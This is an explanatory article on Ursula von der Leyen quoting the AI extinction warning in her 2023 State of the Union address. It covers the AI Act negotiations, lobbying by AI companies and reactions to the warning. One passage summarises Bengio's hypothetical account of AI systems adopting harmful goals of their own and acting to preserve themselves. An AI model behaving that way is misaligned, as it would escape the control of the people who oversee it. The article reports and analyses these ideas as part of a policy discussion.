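# Ursula von der Leyen's 2023 State of the Union citation of AI extinction risk

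## The address, the AI Act in 2023 and the warning that was quoted

On 13 September 2023, in her State of the Union address to the European Parliament, European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen quoted a warning that artificial intelligence (AI) could lead to human extinction. The warning was the *Statement on AI Risk*, a single 22-word sentence. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit organisation in San Francisco, had published it on 30 May 2023 with the signatures of several hundred scientists, company heads and public figures. At the time of the address, the European Union (EU) was still negotiating the AI Act, its law on artificial intelligence.

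### The State of the Union address

In the State of the Union address, the Commission President reviews the past year and sets out priorities for the next. José Manuel Barroso gave the first in September 2010. His successors have also spoken each September, except in European Parliament election years, when the next Commission is still being formed. The EU treaties do not require the speech. The duty to give it comes from a 2010 agreement between the Parliament and the Commission (Baraník, 2026, *The 2026 State of the Union address*).

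The speech resembles the US State of the Union address, but US voters choose their President, who does not answer politically to Congress. The European Parliament elects the Commission President and can remove the whole Commission through a motion of censure, so the address is partly a report to the people who can dismiss the speaker. In the debate that follows, the government holding the Council's rotating presidency speaks and Parliament's political groups give their positions.

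The speech has no legal force. The Commission sets out its plans more firmly in a letter of intent, which the President sends to Parliament and the Council along with the address. In 2023 she sent it to Roberta Metsola, the President of the Parliament, and Pedro Sánchez, the Prime Minister of Spain, whose government then held the Council presidency. According to the European Commission's *State of the Union* (2023), the letter details the laws and other initiatives the Commission intends to pursue over the following year. Parliament and the Council discuss it with the Commission, which then adopts its annual work programme in October. The Commission listed 18 proposed initiatives alongside the 2023 speech, from a wind power package to a space law. One of them, a plan to open European supercomputers to start-ups, mentioned AI.

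The 2023 address was the last of von der Leyen's first term. In its opening lines, she reminded members that Europeans would vote in just under 300 days (von der Leyen, 2023, *2023 State of the Union Address by President von der Leyen*). The Irish Times' *State of the Union starts countdown to 2024 EU elections* (2023) describes the speech as less far-reaching than those of earlier years and notes that she did not say whether she wanted a second term. AI was a small part of the speech. Baraník names the European Green Deal, the Commission's climate programme, as the central theme. He gives AI one sentence, about global governance, responsible innovation and the AI Act, and does not mention extinction.

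### The AI Act in September 2023

Three institutions make most EU laws. The Commission, the EU's executive, drafts the proposal. The directly elected Parliament and the Council of the European Union, where ministers from the member states sit, each settle on their own amendments and must then agree on one text. They usually do this in trilogues, closed negotiations that also include the Commission. The Commission therefore has much more influence over the initial proposal than over the final law. By September 2023 von der Leyen could press the negotiators on the AI Act, but she could not decide its content.

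The Commission had proposed the Act on 21 April 2021. Its legal purpose was to improve the EU's internal market with a single set of rules for AI. According to the first recital, reprinted in EU Monitor's *Considerations on COM(2021)206*, those rules should also protect public interests, chiefly health, safety and fundamental rights. The method came from product regulation. A company would have to show that a risky system met the requirements, and national market surveillance authorities would check systems on sale.

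A company's obligations depended on what people would use its system for. According to the European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021), an official summary of the proposal, the Commission wanted to ban government "social scoring" and systems that manipulate people against their free will, such as a talking toy that encourages children to do something dangerous. It classed software as high-risk if it scored exams, assisted in surgery, weighed evidence for the police or checked travel documents at a border. Developers of such systems would have to meet standards on data, record keeping, human oversight, accuracy and security. Systems in a lighter category would have to meet transparency requirements, and the vast majority of systems, including spam filters and video games, would face no new obligations.

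All of these harms affect particular people in particular settings, such as a pupil given a wrong mark, a patient on the operating table or a traveller at a border post. The extinction warning is instead about the abilities that future AI systems might have, whatever their makers intend them for. A law that sorts systems by intended use does not obviously cover that risk.

The gap had begun to narrow before von der Leyen spoke. On 6 December 2022 the Council unanimously adopted its position, which included provisions on general-purpose AI, meaning systems that can do many different tasks. In May 2023 two parliamentary committees approved a draft position by 84 votes to 7, with 12 abstentions. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* press release, the draft contained separate rules for general-purpose AI and for "foundation models", the large models on which developers build products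 such as chatbots. Both positions were approved before the Center for AI Safety published its one-sentence warning, so the warning cannot explain why the Council and Parliament took up the subject.

The full Parliament adopted its position on 14 June 2023, by 499 votes to 28 with 93 abstentions. According to the European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2023), a progress report on the law, members proposed an AI Office to support consistent application of the Act and coordinate cross-border investigations. They also wanted providers of foundation models to safeguard health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment, democracy and the rule of law. This list was wider than the Commission's, but European law already protected everything on it, and human survival was not included as a separate item.

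Trilogues began the same evening with what CDT Europe (2023), the Brussels arm of a digital rights organisation, called a "handshake" meeting. In a second session, on 18 July, the negotiators agreed on some of the less controversial parts and most of the chapter on supporting innovation. They then left the work to technical staff until a third session on 2 and 3 October. Von der Leyen gave her address in that interval. Twelve days later the Spanish presidency sent the member states' ambassadors a note, the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), listing the questions it was reserving for political decision: prohibitions, governance, exceptions for law enforcement, and foundation models and general-purpose AI. The last of these, the part of the Act closest to the warning she quoted, was therefore still undecided.

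### The Statement on AI Risk

The signatories declared, "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", and placed that risk alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Extinction here means the death of all humans. Commentators often write "existential risk" instead, a wider term that also covers outcomes in which people survive but permanently lose their prospects.

The sentence followed a longer and more contentious letter from March 2023, in which more than 1,000 researchers and technology leaders, including Elon Musk, called on AI laboratories to pause for six months the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, complained that the letter lacked technical nuance about where a pause was needed. David Krueger, an AI researcher then at the University of Cambridge, suggested a single sentence that more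 people could sign.

Dan Hendrycks, the Center's director, told Meyer (2023), in *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.'s dangers*, that the statement was short because the core message of a longer text can get lost and people may object to small details. He told The New York Times that a long list of interventions would have diluted the message. The Columbia Journalism Review gave a blunter explanation, that the signatories did not necessarily agree on what the threat might look like or how to stop it.

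The Center for AI Safety wrote in a short preamble that experts found it hard to voice concern about the most severe risks. The list of names was also meant to create "common knowledge" that many of them shared this concern. The term comes from game theory, where a fact is common knowledge if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. A researcher who worries about extinction but keeps quiet for fear of looking foolish has less to fear once several hundred colleagues have signed in public.

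Those colleagues included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most cited computer scientists, who had shared the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for their work on deep learning. Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who headed three leading AI companies, also signed. So did more than 100 professors of AI, some of them from Chinese universities. Signatories from outside the field included the climate campaigner Bill McKibben and Kersti Kaljulaid, a former President of Estonia. Goudarzi (2023), in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, reported more than 350 signatories on the first day. The Center for AI Safety checked each signature by email or personal contact, according to its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023).

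Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, did not sign, and neither did any leader of Meta, where he worked. The list showed that concern about extinction was respectable among eminent researchers, but not how common it was, because the Center was collecting supporters and did not survey the field.

The German broadcaster DW observed in *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) that the signatories did not specify the risks, their severity, how to reduce them or who should be responsible for doing so. They also gave no probability or date. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at one in a hundred and someone who puts it at one in two could both sign the statement, provided they think the risk deserves as much attention as governments give to pandemics. The comparison is about priority and does not imply that the dangers are equally likely. The Center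 blurred this distinction in the headline of its press release, which described the risk as "on Scale with Nuclear War".

The warning did not explain how AI could cause extinction. Shortly before, the Center had circulated an account by Bengio, which DW summarised. Bengio expected that AI systems would soon be able to pursue goals by acting in the real world, and he described four ways this might harm people. A malicious person could give a system a harmful goal. A well-meaning person could specify a goal badly. A system could adopt intermediate goals of its own that serve the original purpose but do too much harm. Competition among systems could, over time, favour those that act to preserve themselves. Bengio recommended more safety research and, for the time being, a ban on AI systems that pursue goals in the real world. The signatories of the warning did not commit themselves to his account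 or his recommendations.

### First objections

Critics responded within hours. Emily Bender, a computational linguist at the University of Washington, wrote that people should worry about the real harm corporations do in the name of AI, not about Skynet, the computer in the *Terminator* films. She meant harms such as data theft, energy use, bias and the pollution of public information, and she thought the companies were warning about dangerous AI to draw attention away from them. Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist and prominent critic of the large AI companies, objected that some of those raising the alarm had put billions of dollars into the technology. She and the philosopher Émile Torres also linked the Statement to a group of ideologies that includes longtermism, the view that effects on the far future should weigh heavily in present decisions.

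Others suspected that the statement was public relations. Meyer argued in Fortune that its lack of detail must have attracted people like Altman, since it made their technology sound powerful without committing them to anything that might later limit their options. A related charge was regulatory capture, in which rules or regulators come to serve the industry they are meant to control. Critics could point to Altman's own conduct that spring, when he asked the US Congress to regulate AI but also threatened to withdraw OpenAI from Europe because he thought the EU's rules went too far. He then partly took back the threat.

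The charge plausibly explains some of the signatures. It is a much weaker explanation for Hinton's, since he had left Google the month before and could now criticise companies freely, or for the signatures of the many professors with no AI company to protect. A signatory's motive does not settle whether the danger is real, but it does matter when a government decides how far to let the same companies advise it on what to do.

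Hendrycks rejected the charge of distraction, saying that societies can manage several risks at once. He counted bias, misinformation and cyberattacks among the urgent ones. A week later, in *AI Safety Newsletter #9*, the Center for AI Safety backed a proposal from the AI Now Institute, a research group concerned with present harms, to make developers legally liable for the damage their systems cause. Such liability would cover both copyright infringement and chemical weapons. Some remedies therefore serve both camps, but this does not fully answer the objection about attention, because ministers and negotiators have limited time and discussing extinction leaves them less of it for exam software or police databases.

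When the Columbia Journalism Review asked him about the Statement, John Mecklin, the editor of the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, said scientists disagreed on whether a machine superintelligence would ever exist and how long it might take. He still thought the warnings would be useful if they led governments to take the dangers of AI seriously and begin planning how to manage them.

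## How the warning reached the speech, May to September 2023

Von der Leyen quoted the Statement on AI Risk in her speech fifteen weeks after it was published. Neither she nor the Commission appears to have explained in public who suggested quoting it, or when. Press reports, official notices and released Commission files give the dates of most of the relevant meetings and announcements, but any link between these events and the quotation is an inference.

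### The week of the Statement

Two AI companies were already in talks with the Commission when the Center for AI Safety published its one-sentence statement. On 24 May 2023 Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, met several commissioners in Brussels, according to Liboreiro (2023) in *'We can't afford to wait'*. He and Thierry Breton, the internal market commissioner, proposed an AI Pact, a set of voluntary commitments to cover the period before the AI Act applied, which could last up to three years. That same week Altman threatened to withdraw OpenAI from Europe.

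On Tuesday 30 May, the day the Statement appeared, a Commission spokesperson announced that von der Leyen would meet Altman on Thursday but gave no further detail, Meijer reported for Reuters in *EU's von der Leyen to meet OpenAI CEO Altman on Thursday*. Curzon's *Digital Leaders Urge Action Against "Risk of Extinction" From AI* described the warning and closed with the coming meeting. There is no evidence that one led to the other, despite the timing. Altman was on a tour of world capitals, and his threat gave the Commission reason enough to see him. He was also looking for a European office and was due to meet Breton in June, according to TNW's *OpenAI CEO teases European HQ ahead of fresh talks with EU* (2023).

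Von der Leyen and OpenAI's chief executive did meet. *EU chief meets Open AI CEO, says 'We must mitigate AI risks'*, a news digest of 2 June (Goyal, 2023), quoted her Twitter post, which included a photograph of them together. She wrote that AI could bring great progress, "but we must mitigate risks and build trust", and that the EU would work with global partners towards trustworthy AI. The time and place of the meeting are less certain. TNW had expected it to be in Brussels on 1 June, but von der Leyen spent at least part of that day at a summit in Moldova, where she held talks with Volodymyr Zelenskyy, according to the President of Ukraine (2023).

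"Mitigating" is also the first word of the Statement, but this is weak evidence that she had the Statement in mind, because officials often use the word when writing about risk. Her post did not mention extinction, and no minutes of the conversation are public.

The press does not appear to have reported any other meeting that summer between von der Leyen and the head of an AI company. Commissioners have to disclose such meetings. Jourová (2023) told Parliament that August, in *Answer given by Vice-President Jourová on behalf of the European Commission*, that since 2014 they have published their own and their advisers' meetings with organisations on EU policy. The entries name the parties and the subject, but they would not show whether Altman brought up the Statement.

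OpenAI had more contact with officials below the President. The cabinet, or private office, of Margrethe Vestager, the executive vice-president for digital policy and competition, met the company on 31 March, according to Vranken (2023), in *Meetings on the AI Act*, and again on 31 May. Henning (2023), in *Documents related to 31.05.2023 meeting with OpenAI*, obtained the papers on the second meeting through an EU access-to-documents request. They include a request from OpenAI to meet Vestager herself. On 31 May she was in Luleå, Sweden, for a meeting of the EU-US Trade and Technology Council, where she and Antony Blinken, the US Secretary of State, joined a panel on large AI models, according to the European Commission's *EU-US Trade and Technology council* (2023).

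On 4 May 2023, Da Silva asked the Commission's digital department, DG CONNECT, for its papers on OpenAI in *Exchanges with OpenAI*. The reply took more than six months, so it came after the speech. The released files include reports of two meetings in 2022 and one on 31 March 2023 between OpenAI and Roberto Viola, the department's director-general. The Commission was therefore already in contact with OpenAI before the Statement was published.

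OpenAI's known requests in those contacts were about the AI Act. Perrigo (2023), in *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation*, used Commission documents to show that the company had sought lighter obligations while Altman was publicly calling for global regulation. Several of OpenAI's proposed amendments ended up in the text Parliament approved on 14 June.

### Other voices in Brussels that summer

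At the G7 summit in Hiroshima in May, von der Leyen said that AI systems should be "accurate, reliable, safe and non-discriminatory" wherever they came from. This was the language of the AI Act, and it describes products that work properly and treat people fairly.

In a BBC interview in June, Vestager said that AI might pose a risk of extinction but that this was quite unlikely. She was more worried that people would face discrimination, for example when a bank used AI to decide on a mortgage or a local authority used it to decide on social services. Global Government Forum covered the discrimination concern under the headline *AI could deny vulnerable citizens public services, fears EU chief*. Vestager was the most senior commissioner for digital policy, and if the speechwriters had followed her line, they would have led with discrimination. She went on unpaid leave in early September, at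 the end of the drafting period, to seek the presidency of the European Investment Bank.

Breton spoke mainly about business and rules. In a blog post based on an interview with *Le Parisien*, which the European Commission (2023) published in June, he said innovation and safety "go hand in hand" and promised AI start-ups legal certainty. He announced a trip to South Korea and Japan to discuss AI, in line with the G7's call for global coordination. Later that month he met Altman and Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, in California. Both supported government oversight of AI, according to Gulf News' *Zuckerberg, Altman offer support for EU regulation of AI*.

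Brando Benifei, one of Parliament's two lead negotiators on the AI Act, took a position between Altman's and Vestager's. When Vanham (2023) asked him in an interview for Fortune whether he shared Altman's fear of extinction, Benifei answered that the existential risks "should not be underestimated but not over-debated either", and that reality was about the present, not apocalyptic scenarios.

Company leaders also disagreed with one another. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, told Euronews that AI was not an existential threat (Pitchers, 2023, *Microsoft chief says AI is 'not an existential risk' to mankind*), although Microsoft's chief technology officer had signed the Statement. Smith was in Brussels on 29 June to promote the company's ideas for regulation. In his speech there, which he published as *Advancing AI governance in Europe and internationally* (2023), he argued that focusing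 on AI's opportunities was not enough.

Von der Leyen could have found support in Brussels for almost any level of emphasis on extinction risk. The people closest to the AI Act mostly put present harms first, and she departed from their usual language by quoting the extinction warning.

### The G7 and the White House

Two international initiatives certainly fed into the AI passage, because von der Leyen referred to both. The first was the Hiroshima Process, which the G7 leaders launched at their May summit to discuss governing generative AI, which produces text and images. The EU takes part in the G7, so von der Leyen was involved from the start. On 7 September, six days before her speech, the G7's digital ministers agreed to work on guiding principles and a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI.

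The other was an agreement between the White House and seven companies: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. On 21 July the companies promised, among other things, to have outsiders test their models before release, to protect the models against theft and to develop ways of marking AI-generated content. The promises were voluntary and resembled the AI Pact that Breton was promoting in Europe. Von der Leyen mentioned the two together.

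Neither initiative focused on extinction, so they explain the policy context of the quotation better than the quotation itself. The speechwriters must have finished the AI passage after 21 July, since it mentions the seven companies' agreement, but they could have chosen the quotation earlier.

### AI safety advocates

The Future of Life Institute, a US nonprofit concerned with threats to humanity's survival, had opened a Brussels office in mid-2021, as negotiations on the AI Act began, and had published the March 2023 pause letter. NEWS.am, summarising a Politico article, described a team of three under Mark Brakel, a former Dutch diplomat, that had influenced some of the most disputed parts of the Act, sometimes against Google and Microsoft. The team wanted, among other things, a broader ban on AI that manipulates people. The Commission had proposed to ban only "subliminal" methods, which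 Brakel considered a loophole. Dragoș Tudorache, who led Parliament's work on the Act jointly with Benifei, was pressing for a broader ban.

Kai Zenner, an adviser to a centre-right member of Parliament, found the team pragmatic and competent, if sometimes too worried about technology. Others distrusted its wealthy backers, who included Musk, and its ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has directed much money to preventing extinction. Some also feared that the team would distract from more pressing problems.

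The institute's known work was on the text of the Act, with members of Parliament and their staff. There is no public evidence that it or The Future Society, a nonprofit that works on AI governance, spoke to von der Leyen's office about the speech. LobbyFacts' *The Future Society* lists seven meetings between that group and senior Commission officials since late 2014. LobbyFacts, which republishes the Commission's lists, warns that they leave out meetings with lower-ranking staff. An advocate's conversation with a junior official or email to a speechwriter would not appear in those lists.

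### How the address is written

The Commission does not publish drafts of the State of the Union address. Usually its departments send in proposals and facts, the Secretariat-General coordinates them, and the President's cabinet decides what to keep. Speechwriters write the text, and the President and her closest advisers then revise it. Parliament can influence the content earlier, because under the 2010 agreement its committees discuss the coming year's priorities with commissioners before September.

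Some of the AI passage looks like departmental work. The plan to open supercomputers to start-ups, for instance, needed people who knew what the machines could do and which rules governed access to them. The quotation needed no such expertise, so anyone who had seen it in a newspaper and had a say over the draft could have proposed it. This is a guess from the content, and the proposal could have come from DG CONNECT, a commissioner's adviser or the President's own office.

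The requests about OpenAI on AsktheEU, a website where people file access-to-documents requests and publish the replies, concern Vestager's cabinet and DG CONNECT. None appears to ask about von der Leyen's meeting with Altman or this part of the speech. The Commission may withhold internal papers if releasing them would seriously undermine its decision-making, unless an overriding public interest requires their release. A request could still succeed, since the Commission disclosed its sources for a different speech in 2025.

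### Competing explanations

Suspicion of the companies rests on their access to von der Leyen and the Commission. Altman had signed the Statement and met von der Leyen within days of its publication, the only known contact that summer between her and a prominent signatory. In *Byte by byte* (2023), Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, counted 97 meetings on AI held by senior Commission officials that year. Of these, 84 were with industry and trade associations, 12 with civil society, and one with academics or research institutes. Google alone had ten with commissioners and their cabinets. Meetings peaked in June and July, just after Parliament adopted its position.

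The group repeated the charge of distraction that critics had made in May, and added that the focus on existential risk got the large companies political access and let them make voluntary promises about a distant future. This is a plausible account of who benefited, but the companies could have benefited from the sentence without influencing it. The meeting count also covers every AI subject and many officials, so it is weak evidence of what von der Leyen's own advisers heard.

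The companies' requests fit the theory only in part. In early September Google told member states that the Act should cover only the most capable foundation models, and those only in high-risk uses. Microsoft wanted to remove references to independent experts. A President's warning of extinction might strengthen the case for the outside checks that Microsoft was resisting, but a warning about the most powerful systems could also support a law that left the rest alone, which suited both companies. On the day of the speech, DIGITALEUROPE, which represents the technology industry, complained of a "pessimistic portrayal of AI" in *Our reaction to Ursula von der Leyen's State of the European Union* (2023). That complaint is hard to reconcile with the idea that the industry as a whole wanted the passage, though an individual company might have. Minutes showing that Altman raised the Statement,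 or a follow-up letter from OpenAI to von der Leyen's cabinet, would be much better evidence than the timing of their meeting.

Advocates may have brought the warning to the speech. They had wanted governments to take extinction risk seriously for years, and the Future of Life Institute had shown that it could influence EU legislation. But its documented influence was in Parliament, and a different organisation published the Statement. An email or briefing from an advocate to the President's office or DG CONNECT, dated before the AI passage was drafted, would strengthen the case.

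A simpler possibility is that someone in the cabinet read about the Statement in the news. It received wide coverage, was short enough to quote in full, and had signatories who needed little introduction. Von der Leyen credited it to "hundreds of leading AI developers, academics and experts" without naming any of them or the Center for AI Safety. A speechwriter who knew the Statement only from the press could have written that description, but so could one who received it from Altman or an advocate. A press summary in the drafting file, or a draft with a link to a news article, would support this explanation.

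None of these routes explains why the President wanted the sentence, but the text of the speech gives some indication. After the quotation she said the window for guiding the technology was narrowing, called for a global framework in which Europe should lead, then praised the AI Act and urged its quick adoption. A warning from the technology's own developers made these requests look more urgent. Altman's signature was especially useful to her because he had complained about the EU's rules.

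Von der Leyen also had competition from other governments. In June Britain had announced that it would host a global summit on AI safety in the autumn, and in July the White House had secured promises from AI companies. The EU's own AI law was unfinished and dealt mostly with everyday uses of AI. By quoting a warning about human extinction, she could claim a place in the wider discussion of AI safety.

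This political explanation has the most support because it rests on words she spoke. It is still an inference about her motives, and a sincere fear of extinction would have produced much the same passage. Her advisers' comments on successive drafts could distinguish the two explanations. If the call for European leadership was already in the draft when someone added the warning to strengthen it, the main purpose was probably persuasion. If the quotation came first and her advisers built the proposals around it, she more likely started from the danger.

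## What von der Leyen said on 13 September 2023

Von der Leyen began her address in Strasbourg shortly after nine in the morning and reached AI about halfway through. By then she had defended the Green Deal, announced an anti-subsidy investigation into Chinese electric cars, praised Europe's farmers in German and described the economic problems of labour shortages, inflation and red tape for small companies. After AI she moved on to Africa, migration, the war in Ukraine and the enlargement of the EU to more than 30 members. The AI passage is about 550 words long, less than a tenth of the speech.

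She mentioned AI briefly in three other places. She listed it among the things first-time voters would think about, along with war, climate change and their chances of finding a job or a house. She described it as a labour-market challenge that employers and unions would discuss at a summit in 2024, and as a technology that needed European funding. She did not suggest in any of these remarks that AI endangered human survival.

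Parliament's press release, reprinted on Europalov's Norwegian page *Årstale av Europakommisjonens president i Europaparlamentet 13.9.2023 med pressemelding* (2023), listed AI last in its headline, after Ukraine, the Green Deal, the economy and China. According to Sifted's *EU will allow European AI startups to use supercomputers*, much of the speech was about European competitiveness, particularly in technology. The AI passage came soon after von der Leyen announced that Mario Draghi, the former head of the European Central Bank, would write a report on European competitiveness.

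### From the promise to the warning

She drew on the EU's record on the internet to discuss AI. She said the internet had connected people but also brought disinformation, harmful content and risks to privacy. Europe had responded with the Digital Services Act and the Digital Markets Act, which regulate online platforms and the largest technology companies. She called this a historic achievement and said the same should be true for AI. The Next Web's *EU president* (2023) took its headline from her claim that Europe was a "global pioneer" of digital rights.

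She went on to say that AI would improve healthcare, boost productivity and address climate change, but gave no examples. She then warned against underestimating the threats and quoted the Statement on AI Risk in full, including its comparison with pandemics and nuclear war. This was a new subject for the Commission. In *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy*, a critical essay for the research and advocacy group AlgorithmWatch, Kayser-Bril (2026) notes that the Commission's documents from 2021 did not list societal collapse among the risks of AI.

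Von der Leyen then described AI in her own words as a general technology with a vast range of civilian and military uses. She said it was "moving faster than even its developers anticipated", which left "a narrowing window of opportunity" to guide it responsibly. She offered no evidence that AI was outpacing its developers' expectations. *The robots are coming…*, a column by the Dutch computer scientist Felienne from the week after the speech, cited forecasts that had overestimated the pace of AI, such as Hinton's 2016 prediction that it would make radiologists redundant within five years. The example shows that developers can misjudge the pace of AI, but not that they had overestimated it in 2023.

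Von der Leyen did not say what would close the window. She may have meant that AI systems could become too capable to control, as people worried about extinction fear, or that other governments or companies could set the rules before the EU finished its law. In her next sentence, she said that Europe should lead the way on a global framework, which fits the second meaning better but does not exclude the first.

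### The published text and the spoken version

The English text on the Commission's website is the prepared version of the speech. The European Parliament's verbatim report of the sitting, published under the Irish title *Tuarascáil focal ar fhocal na n-imeachtaí* (2023), records her actual words. The AI passage differs in several places between the two.

| Subject | Published text | In the chamber |
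|---|---|---|
| Benefits | AI will improve healthcare, productivity and the climate | Adds "without any question" and "We need it" |
| Threats | "the very real threats" | "the real threats coming from AI – mostly GenAI" |
| The warning | Experts "warned us recently" | Experts "warned recently"; adds "and I quote" |
| Scientific panel | Members "all around the table" | Members "all around the world" |
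| Supercomputers | Start-ups can train their models | Adds "but in a responsible way" |
| Early compliance | Companies commit before the Act is in force | Adds "because we cannot lose time anymore" |
| Global standards | Ends with safe and ethical use | Adds "Our people deserve it" |

The most important change in the spoken version concerns the threats. In the published text, the extinction warning directly follows "the very real threats", so readers will naturally take extinction to be one of them. In the chamber, von der Leyen attributed most of the threats to generative AI (GenAI), a limit the Statement does not contain. In 2023 politicians usually associated generative AI with fake images and disinformation, and she had mentioned disinformation a minute earlier. She may therefore have had these familiar harms in mind and quoted a much graver warning to support her point.

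She may instead have meant that the danger of extinction would come from the newest models. This would have been reasonable, since the companies whose leaders had signed the Statement were building their most capable systems with generative methods. Nothing else in the passage shows which she meant.

Saying "We need it" also shifted the emphasis toward AI's benefits. The published text sets benefits against threats, but in the chamber von der Leyen first told members that Europe needed the technology. After that, they were unlikely to hear her warning as a reason to stop developing AI.

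These changes do not prove that she had second thoughts about the quotation, because she improvised throughout the speech. In the section on enlargement she addressed members as "Honourable Member States", and when they laughed she joked about the next line of her script. Speakers often say "and I quote" because listeners cannot see quotation marks, though the words could also suggest distance from the warning. The stenographers noted applause at the end of the AI passage and none after the warning.

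The Commission's official translations introduced further differences. The German version, *Rede von Präsidentin von der Leyen zur Lage der Union 2023*, carries the standard note that the spoken word prevails, so the remark about GenAI takes precedence over the published wording. The German also makes the warning more explicit by referring to the extinction of human beings, where the English has only "risk of extinction from AI". In the German, start-ups will use the supercomputers to try out their business models, while in the English they will use them to train AI models.

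### What she proposed

Von der Leyen built her global framework on three "pillars", which she called guardrails, governance and guiding innovation. They contained five proposals.

On guardrails, she asked Parliament and the Council to adopt the AI Act as soon as possible. She recalled her promise to set out a legislative approach in her first 100 days in office, though the Commission took well over a year to propose the Act. She did not ask the negotiators to change the text in response to the warning, and she did not mention the unsettled rules on foundation models. The Act would not cover all the uses she had listed, because the Commission's proposal exempted AI built only for military purposes. Quick adoption would still have helped somewhat, because it would have given regulators powers over AI companies that later laws could extend.

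In a speech later that year, the European Commission (2023) explained the guardrail metaphor, saying that guardrails are not barriers because they keep traffic on the road and let it proceed safely. It also called for developers to take on more responsibility as their models become more capable, and for public authorities to have powers to intervene. These principles are closer to the extinction warning than anything von der Leyen said about guardrails in September.

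Under governance, she proposed an AI counterpart to the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research for governments. The Italian news agency ANSA (2023) led its report with this idea and put the extinction warning further down. Of the five proposals, this one is most clearly connected to the Statement, whose signatories had not said how AI might cause extinction or how likely that was. A panel could examine both questions and tell governments where researchers disagreed.

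The panel could not restrain anyone, however. Governments use the IPCC's findings as they see fit, and its major assessments take years, which is slow for a technology that von der Leyen had just described as advancing faster than its developers expected. She also wanted technology companies on the panel. They know things about their models that outsiders do not, but they would be helping to judge the danger of their own products. She wanted the panel to cover the benefits of AI as well as the risks.

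Supercomputer access for start-ups was part of guiding innovation, and it was the only one of the five that she introduced with "I can announce today". According to Agence Europe's *Ursula von der Leyen announces forthcoming initiative*, the Commission would present legislation building on the EU's supercomputing programme, but had not given a date. Techzine's *EU launches plan to give AI startups access to supercomputers* put the number of supercomputers at eight, with two more powerful ones to follow in Germany and France, and reported that start-ups would have to comply with the coming AI Act to use the machines.

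This proposal would, if anything, add to extinction risk, since it would help more companies train AI models. The added danger was probably small, because start-ups sharing public machines were unlikely to overtake OpenAI or Google. The condition of responsible use might also have spread better habits among developers. But the proposal's main purpose was economic, and EU institutions later had more reason to recall it than the rest of the passage. In January 2024 the European Commission's *Commission launches AI innovation package to support Artificial Intelligence startups and SMEs* (2024) cited the address for its offer to start-ups developing "trustworthy" AI, and the Council of the EU cited it in similar terms in a legal text that year.

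She also wanted AI companies to commit voluntarily to the principles of the AI Act before it came into force, and cited the seven companies' agreement with the White House as an example of the dialogue she wanted. Early commitments would save time, which matters if the window for guiding AI is closing. But a company could refuse or leave, and the Act was written mainly for harms other than extinction. The American companies' promise to let outsiders test their models was more relevant to that risk.

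Kayser-Bril objects that von der Leyen praised these voluntary rules "a few seconds" after the warning. She praised them about 400 words later, or roughly three minutes of speech, and asked for a binding law in between. He is still right that she had invoked a risk on the scale of nuclear war and was content, for the time being, with promises from the companies creating it.

Finally, she called for minimum global standards for the "safe and ethical use of AI". A global approach suits extinction risk because one country's restraint would not protect it from a dangerous system built elsewhere. But the word "use" narrows the proposal, because preventing the unintended goals that worried Bengio depends on how developers train and test a system before anyone uses it. She did not say who would write the standards or whether they would be binding.

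### What she left out

Von der Leyen told Parliament that the threats were real, and she plainly approved of the warning she quoted. But the claim that AI could kill everyone appeared only in the quotation, not in her own words. The following month, the Carnegie Endowment's *Generative AI Poses Challenges for Europe* (2023) identified the Center for AI Safety as the source of the warning.

She also did not explain how extinction might happen or estimate how likely it was, though few leaders would explain a disputed scientific scenario in a speech covering a whole continent's politics. The omission made her proposals harder to judge. A panel might help if the main problem was ignorance, but a risk from competition between companies would call for agreed limits on all of them.

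Von der Leyen did not propose a pause, a cap on the computing power used to train a model, a licence for the largest developers or a ban on any kind of advanced system. Bengio and the signatories of the March letter had asked for limits of this kind in the spring. In *Updates from Campaign for AI Safety*, campaigners who shared their fear welcomed the speech among other signs of progress, but wrote that no current legislative proposal would prevent or delay superintelligent AI.

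That morning she also acted on dangers she considered immediate. She opened an investigation into subsidised Chinese cars, promised to extend temporary protection for Ukrainian refugees, and pointed to a proposed €50 billion for investment and reforms in Ukraine. After the extinction warning, her only new announcement was an offer of supercomputers.

### The Commission's post on X

The Commission also used the quotation in a post on X: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority." Felienne quoted the post in her column for the Dutch radio station BNR and asked why the Commission was suddenly talking about extinction instead of problems it had discussed before, such as deepfakes.

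As she quoted it, the Commission's post contained only the first 12 of the Statement's 22 words. It left out the comparison with pandemics and nuclear war, which indicated how much priority the signatories wanted. Her quotation also has no attribution, though she may have left out a reference to the speech or to the experts. If the original post had none either, the Commission went further than von der Leyen had in her speech, presenting as its own position a sentence she had attributed to others.

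## How MEPs, officials, industry and rights groups reacted, September 2023 to January 2024

Members of the European Parliament (MEPs) debated the address for about two and a half hours, and none discussed the extinction warning. More than 70 MEPs spoke, according to the Parliament's verbatim report. Five mentioned artificial intelligence, each in a single sentence.

### The debate in Strasbourg

Manfred Weber, leader of von der Leyen's group, the centre-right European People's Party, wanted Europe to bring its best minds together on AI and cancer research. Frances Fitzgerald, the group's last speaker, welcomed the President's proposals on "leading the world in artificial intelligence". Alex Agius Saliba, a Maltese Socialist, asked for a quick end to the negotiations on the AI Act, which he listed with laws on platform workers and data. Jordan Bardella of the French far right counted AI among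 Europe's uncertainties, along with Covid, war, demography and the climate. He said that Europe must rouse itself or risk disappearing, by which he meant its decline as a power and a civilisation.

Brando Benifei, one of Parliament's two lead negotiators on the AI Act, called for the courage to put extraordinary technologies such as AI at the service of human beings. He did not mention existential risk, which he had discussed with Fortune earlier in the year. Dragoș Tudorache, the other lead negotiator, did not speak.

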